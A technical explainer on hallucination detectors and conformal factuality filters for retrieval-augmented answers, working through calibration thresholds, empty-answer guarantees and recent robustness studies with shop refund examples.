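Suppose a shop labels 1,000 random answers and finds that 100 are hallucinated. It considers two detectors whose error rates match those Liu and colleagues measured on RAGTruth. The shop uses each detector's yes-or-no verdict and declines to give any answer that the detector flags.

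| Detector | Answer rate | Hallucinated among accepted | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 90% | 32 of 903 (3.5%) | 4.7% |
| gpt-6-sol | 65% | 6 of 647 (0.9%) | 1.8% |

Both detectors would meet a 5% target, and pplx would let the shop answer far more questions. To choose between them after seeing these results, the shop should halve the permitted 5% chance of failure. The bounds would then be just under 5% for pplx and 2.0% for gpt-6-sol. Only gpt-6-sol would meet a 2% target, and the shop would have to decline about a third of its questions.

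These ceilings would no longer hold if the hallucination rate rose sharply. If a change to the document collection doubled the rate from 10% to 20%, pplx would still catch 68.5% of hallucinations, provided they were of the same kind. But the hallucinated share of accepted answers would rise from 3.5% to 7.5%, well above the ceiling, and the shop would need a new labelled sample.

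## Guarantees from removing claims

A system that declines to answer also withholds the claims it got right. Two of the four claims in the refund answer were supported, and the customer could have used both. Conformal factuality instead removes the claims that look doubtful and returns the rest. The threshold for removal is chosen so that a stated share of filtered answers contain no wrong claim. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method for models that answer from memory, and other researchers have since adapted it to RAG.

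### Choosing the threshold

The method uses a calibration set of n answers:

1. Split each calibration answer into claims and label every claim as correct or incorrect.
2. Give each claim a score R(c). A higher score means that the claim looks better supported, the reverse of the detector score S.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that leaves only correct claims. If the filter keeps claims that score above the threshold, this is the highest score of any incorrect claim, or 0 if every claim is correct.
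4. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and use the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In each new answer, remove the claims that score at or below this threshold, and have a language model join the others into readable text.

Suppose a shop has 19 calibration answers and wants 90% of its filtered answers to be free of errors. Then k = (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Twelve of the calibration answers contain no incorrect claim, so their thresholds are 0. The other seven have thresholds of 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.55, 0.71 and 0.86. The 18th smallest threshold is 0.71.

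By the same ranking argument as for a detector, a new answer's own threshold ranks among the lowest 18 of 20 with probability at least 18/20, or 90%. When it does, a cutoff of 0.71 removes every incorrect claim from the answer.

The next table applies four targets to the refund answer, with made-up scores of 0.94 for the 30-day rule, 0.64 for the refund on sale items, 0.35 for the refund to the card and 0.58 for the coat.

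| Target | k | Threshold | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 0 | All four |
| 80% | 16 | 0.47 | 30-day rule, sale items, coat |
| 90% | 18 | 0.71 | 30-day rule |
| 95% | 19 | 0.86 | 30-day rule |

The claim about the coat is correct, but it scores lower than the false claim about sale items, so any threshold that removes the false claim removes both. For a target above 95%, k would be 20, but there are only 19 calibration answers, so the filter would have to remove every claim.

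### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee applies to the whole filtered answer. If the labels record whether the retrieved text D supports each claim, and Y now describes the filtered answer, the guarantee is that P(Y = 1) ≤ 10%. This is much stronger than guaranteeing that 90% of the claims are supported.

*CiteGuard* controls the share of accepted claims that are unsupported, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting the share of answers that contain any unsupported claim. On two question-answering and fact-checking collections, it reduced the share of unsupported claims from 28–31% to below 10% and kept 86–92% of the supported claims. This helps a reader who checks claims one at a time, but if errors were independent, a 10% error rate per claim would still leave at least one error in 65% of ten-claim answers.

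The 90% is also an average over questions. If a fifth of a shop's questions are about deliveries and the rest are about refunds, the shop can meet the target with only 60% of its delivery answers free of errors, provided 97.5% of its refund answers are. The 90% is an average over calibration sets too. With 19 calibration answers, about one set in 20 would give a threshold at which more than 22% of filtered answers contain an error.

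Mohri and Hashimoto call an answer correct if it follows from a chosen reference, which could be a single document or everything a person can find with Google. The guarantee applies to hallucination as defined by Y only if the annotators use D as the reference.

Removing a claim can also change the meaning of what is left. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a coat from the sale. The answer gives the 30-day rule and then says that sale items are excluded, but the filter removes the exclusion because of its low score. The remaining sentence implies that she can return the coat, so the filtered answer is a hallucination even though both claims were supported. Mohri and Hashimoto's main proof allows for this if annotators label the merged text at every possible threshold. To save that work, Mohri and Hashimoto label each claim once and assume that the merged text states exactly what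 the separate claims state.

### The first experiments

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 biography requests, 50 search questions from Natural Questions and 50 mathematics problems. They labelled the claims themselves because they found extensive errors in crowd-workers' labels. The better of their practical scores counts how often a claim reappears in five further answers to the same prompt.

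For the biographies, about 25% to 30% of the original answers had no incorrect claim. Filtering raised this share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On the other two collections, raising the share by about 15 percentage points meant removing about a quarter of the claims from the search answers and a tenth of the steps from the mathematical ones. Over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test halves, the average share stayed close to the target, but individual splits varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Each half had only 25 answers, which is enough to explain most of that variation.

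In RAG, however, repetition does not show that the retrieved text supports a claim.

### Scoring claims with the retrieved text

Conformal-RAG, which Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, keeps the procedure but takes the score from the retrieved passages:

R(c) = max(0, maxⱼ cos(q, dⱼ) × cos(c, dⱼ)),

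where cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. A claim scores high if some passage dⱼ is close to both the question and the claim. The researchers report that this retained up to 60% more good claims than filters without retrieval at the same reliability. They used four collections of questions about Wikipedia and medicine.

Because the score is computed from embeddings, it measures shared topic more than agreement. Suppose the refund policy has a similarity of 0.8 to the customer's question, 0.9 to the false claim about sale items and 0.6 to the correct claim about the coat. The false claim then scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the correct one 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The guarantee still holds, because the threshold is calibrated to account for false claims that score as high as 0.72, but the correct claim about the coat is removed too.

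Conformal-RAG needs no human labels for calibration because a language model labels the claims, using the question, the retrieved text and a known correct answer. The theorem assumes that these labels are right, so in practice the guarantee covers correctness as labelled by the model. Because the model has the known answer, its labels may also combine whether a claim is true with whether the retrieved text supports it. To bound Y, an operator would have to withhold that answer and instruct the model to label claims using D alone.

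### Retrieval in several steps

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the same filter to a system that searches up to three times. After each search, a language model rewrites the query using the results so far, and the system collects up to ten more passages. It scores each claim against everything it has collected. The proof still holds when searches depend on each other, because exchangeability has to hold between questions, and each question enters the calibration set once, with its whole chain of searches.

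The experiments used 60 questions from each of three collections, half for calibration and half for testing, and the results were averaged over 100 random splits. Without filtering, between 55.6% and 76.0% of answers contained only supported claims, depending on the model and the collection. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to between 95.8% and 97.2%. With 30 calibration answers, k is 30 at this target, so the theoretical average is at least 30/31, or 96.8%.

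An agent, by contrast, decides for itself whether to search again. For this case, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) describes a score based on a passage's similarity to the query that first found it, rather than to the customer's question. This is fairer to passages about details the question didn't mention, but it may also favour claims that result from a misguided search. In the earlier example of the invented store credit, the agent searched for how long store credit lasts. A page on that subject closely matches the agent's query, so the claim that the customer has 12 months of credit would score well, although she had asked about returning a coat.

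The table shows both studies' results with a 95% target for two of the three collections.

| Retrieval and model | Natural Questions: answers with any claim left | Of these, fully supported | TriviaQA: answers with any claim left | Of these, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three searches, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 92.6% | 51.4% | 93.8% |
| Up to three searches, GPT-4o-mini | 9.7% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 95.1% |
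| Agent, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.0% | 91.5% | 60.2% | 94.6% |
| Agent, GPT-6 Luna | 17.2% | 89.1% | 51.2% | 95.6% |

The rows do not show whether agents do better than a fixed series of searches, because the studies did not match their questions or conditions. Within each study, every model split and labelled its own claims, so differences between models may reflect how strictly each one labelled. Searching more than once did not obviously leave more answers with no claims. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, Llama kept at least one claim in 21.0% of answers after a single search and 22.0% after up to three.

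The loss also occurred with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. On TriviaQA, 85.3% of its answers were fully supported before filtering. Filtering to a 90% target removed every claim from about a quarter of the answers, and 89.4% of the rest were fully supported, a gain of only four points.

With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, the threshold is the largest of the 30 answers' scores, so it depends on the single highest-scoring claim that the labelling model rejected. If the model rejected that claim by mistake, the threshold can be high enough to remove every claim from many answers.

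### Why an empty answer satisfies the guarantee

The guarantee requires every claim left in the answer to be correct. An answer with no claims meets this condition automatically, since there is no claim in it that could be wrong. The proof depends on this convention. It needs some threshold that is safe for every answer, however bad, and only removing everything is always safe. In their paper on agents, Rehman and Yeh separate the two ways of succeeding:

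P(success) = 1 − P(N) + P(N) × P(all claims supported | N),

where N is the event that at least one claim remains. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions with a 95% target, empty answers contribute 82.8 percentage points and supported answers about 15.4, for a total of roughly 98%. The system meets its target mostly by saying nothing.

GPT-4o-mini's results on the same collection are worse. At the 95% target, 3.57% of all answers contained an unsupported claim after filtering, but only 9.7% contained any claim, so about 37% of the non-empty answers had an error. The published rate of full support among non-empty answers, 71.7%, implies an error rate of 28%, because it gives each random split equal weight, however few non-empty answers remained in it. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of non-empty answers from 64.6% to 9.7% but raised full support among them only from 70.3% to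 71.7%, which is much the same result as discarding answers at random.

An empty answer is acceptable for some uses. A shop, for example, can pass the question to an employee. But the shop cannot work out from the target alone how many questions its staff would have to handle, so it also needs to know the share of non-empty answers and the error rate among them.

### A stress test with perfect retrieval

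In March 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues published the most extensive test of these filters, *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* They assume perfect retrieval, meaning that the text given to the model always contains the answer or enough information to derive it. This isolates the filter from search errors but makes the test easier than live use.

They used three kinds of task:

- **Biographies:** 601 people, each with their Wikipedia page as the reference, including 198 less well-known people whom a model is less likely to remember.
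- **Mathematics:** problems from the MATH collection, for which gpt-5-nano wrote the background knowledge that served as the reference.
- **Search questions:** Natural Questions, with the annotated long answer as the reference and the short answer as the correct result.

The model gpt-5-nano also split the answers and labelled the claims. On 200 claims from the biographies, it agreed with two graduate students on 76.5% and 77.0% of labels, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model labels about as well as a person. But roughly a quarter of the labels are open to dispute, which is a lot for a threshold that depends on the highest-scoring errors.

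Since the reference always contains what the model needs, an empty answer is always a failure here. The usual measure, empirical factuality, counts it as a success. The researchers therefore report several measures together:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Empirical factuality | Share of filtered answers without an incorrect claim, including empty ones |
| Power | Average share of correct claims that the filter keeps |
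| Non-empty rate | Share of answers with at least one claim left |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Empirical factuality among non-empty answers only |
| Sufficient correctness | Share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same share among answers that had enough before filtering |

The last measure separates damage the filter does from weaknesses in the original answer, because a filter cannot add a missing fact. Across the models, power was low at high targets, whichever score the filter used.

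Three choices each helped the filter keep more correct claims: showing the reference to the scoring model, asking for a number instead of a yes or no, and averaging five scores. Asking the model to reason step by step or to highlight evidence gave no reliable benefit. Larger scoring models were not consistently better, and Qwen3-0.6B did as well as a version of Qwen3 more than 50 times its size.

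### Calibration on another model's claims

Chen and colleagues then deliberately violated the exchangeability assumption by calibrating the filter on 50 of the GPT-4 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled and applying it to answers from smaller open models. For comparison, they also calibrated it on 50 examples from the open model being tested.

With the GPT-4 examples, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics. With Qwen3-4B, filtering by some entailment scores kept factuality above the target, but only by discarding many correct claims. With Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M, the same scores failed to keep it above the target. An operator who replaces the answering model should therefore recalibrate, even if customers keep asking the same questions.

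The experiment changed the labelling method as well as the answering model. People had labelled the GPT-4 claims using Google and accepted subjective statements, whereas gpt-5-nano labelled the test claims against the reference. This difference may explain some of the shortfall.

Exchangeability can also fail earlier, during retrieval. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, used a conformal method to keep only passages that probably came from the right source. This improved answer quality by up to 6% on some datasets. They warn that the guarantee does not hold in general, because exchangeability depends on how the operator sets up the retriever.

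### False claims added on purpose

In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims in each test answer with false ones. They had gpt-5-nano rewrite each claim as a plausible hallucination, and kept the result only if the model classified it as a claim it could have generated. They did not change the calibration answers.

On all three collections, factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims grew. On mathematics, replacing 10% was enough to make it fall rapidly, perhaps because a false step can differ from a correct one by a single number. Setting a very high target recovered some of the loss but left few correct claims.

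Adding even a small share of false claims can greatly reduce the share of answers without an error. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of filtered ten-claim answers are free of errors, and each added false claim has a 30% chance of passing the filter. Adding one false claim per answer lowers the error-free share to 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. Adding five lowers it to about 15%, if the claims pass independently.

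Chen and colleagues also tried adding false claims to the calibration answers. When 25% of the test claims were replaced with false ones, calibrating with 10% false claims left factuality well below the target. Calibrating with 25% brought it to about the target, and 50% made the filter stricter than necessary. But the non-empty rate fell steeply even when the calibration and test shares matched, because the added claims scored nearly as high as correct ones and pushed the threshold above the scores of both. An operator would also have to know the share of false claims in the test answers in advance.

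These tests are severe, and a model told to invent errors may not make the ones that occur naturally. The tests more closely resemble a system that starts making a kind of mistake absent from its calibration answers. The guarantee gives no protection in that case, and measuring empirical factuality would reveal the problem only after someone labelled new answers.

### Entailment models and LLM scorers

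On the biographies, an entailment model that compares each claim with the whole reference matched or beat the LLM scorers. Chen and colleagues estimate that a single pass takes 4.9 × 10¹¹ operations for the entailment model and 1.44 × 10¹³ for gpt-oss-20b, about 29 times as many. Their claim that the entailment model uses less than a hundredth of the LLM scorers' computation holds if the LLM scorer averages five passes, as it did in several of the experiments. On mathematics, the LLM scorers kept more correct claims and left fewer answers empty.

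This seems to conflict with the failures of Sinha's detector, which relied partly on entailment, on HaluEval and of AlignScore and HHEM on FaithBench.

The findings are compatible, partly because Chen and colleagues compare scorers with each other. The small model did as well as the LLM scorers they tested, which were open models, many of them small, but neither kept many correct claims at high targets. Their task also suits entailment models because each check compares one short claim with one clean reference, whereas Sinha scored whole answers and FaithBench deliberately uses difficult articles. An entailment model is a sensible first choice for a team that splits its answers into claims, but the team should compare it with a strong LLM judge on its own labelled answers.

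### Proposed repairs

The guarantee can hold on average and still fail for some subjects. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtered answers were much less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data. They address this by guaranteeing the target within each group of questions that the operator names in advance, such as questions about refunds or deliveries. Conformal-RAG does the same. A guarantee for every individual question is impossible without strong assumptions or a filter that removes nearly every claim.

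Group guarantees also protect against changes in the mix of questions. If 90% of refund answers and 90% of delivery answers are free of errors, so are 90% of the answers in any mix of the two. The guarantees don't protect against changes within a group, such as a new answering model or delivery policy. They also need more labels. With separate thresholds and a 95% target, each group needs at least 19 calibration answers, and with exactly 19, the group's threshold is the highest of their scores.

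Cherian and colleagues address empty answers by varying the stated probability. For each question, their method looks for a probability at which the filter can keep at least 70% of the claims. In one example, a 90% guarantee removes almost all of an answer about the shingles vaccine, while a 63% guarantee leaves it nearly intact. On medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the measured rates well. This is more honest than labelling an empty answer a success, but a patient may not know what to do with an answer that has a 63% chance of being error-free.

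They also train the score itself to keep more claims. At a fixed 90% target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. Training the score is the only one of these repairs that improves how well the filter separates correct claims from incorrect ones.

Reweighting handles a known change in the questions by giving more weight to calibration answers that resemble the new ones. Wang and colleagues used this approach for detectors. Suppose 90 of a shop's 100 calibration answers are about refunds and 10 are about deliveries, and deliveries grow to half of all questions. The shop would give each delivery answer a weight of 5 and each refund answer a weight of 0.56. The weighted set is about as informative as 36 equally weighted answers, because the ten delivery answers carry half the weight.

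The method assumes that delivery answers contain the same errors, with the same scores, as the earlier answers. That assumption fails when the operator changes the answering model. It also fails in Chen and colleagues' test with added false claims, which changed the claims but not the questions, so no weighting of the earlier answers could represent the new errors.

An operator who cares about what customers read can bound the error rate among non-empty answers. The calculation is the same as for selective answering, using a fresh labelled sample and leaving out the empty answers. A 5% ceiling again requires at least 59 answers without an error. If half of all answers are non-empty after filtering, the operator needs to run about 120 questions to collect 59, and if only 9.7% are, about 610. GPT-4o-mini's filtered answers on Natural Questions would almost certainly fail this test, although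 they passed the conformal one.
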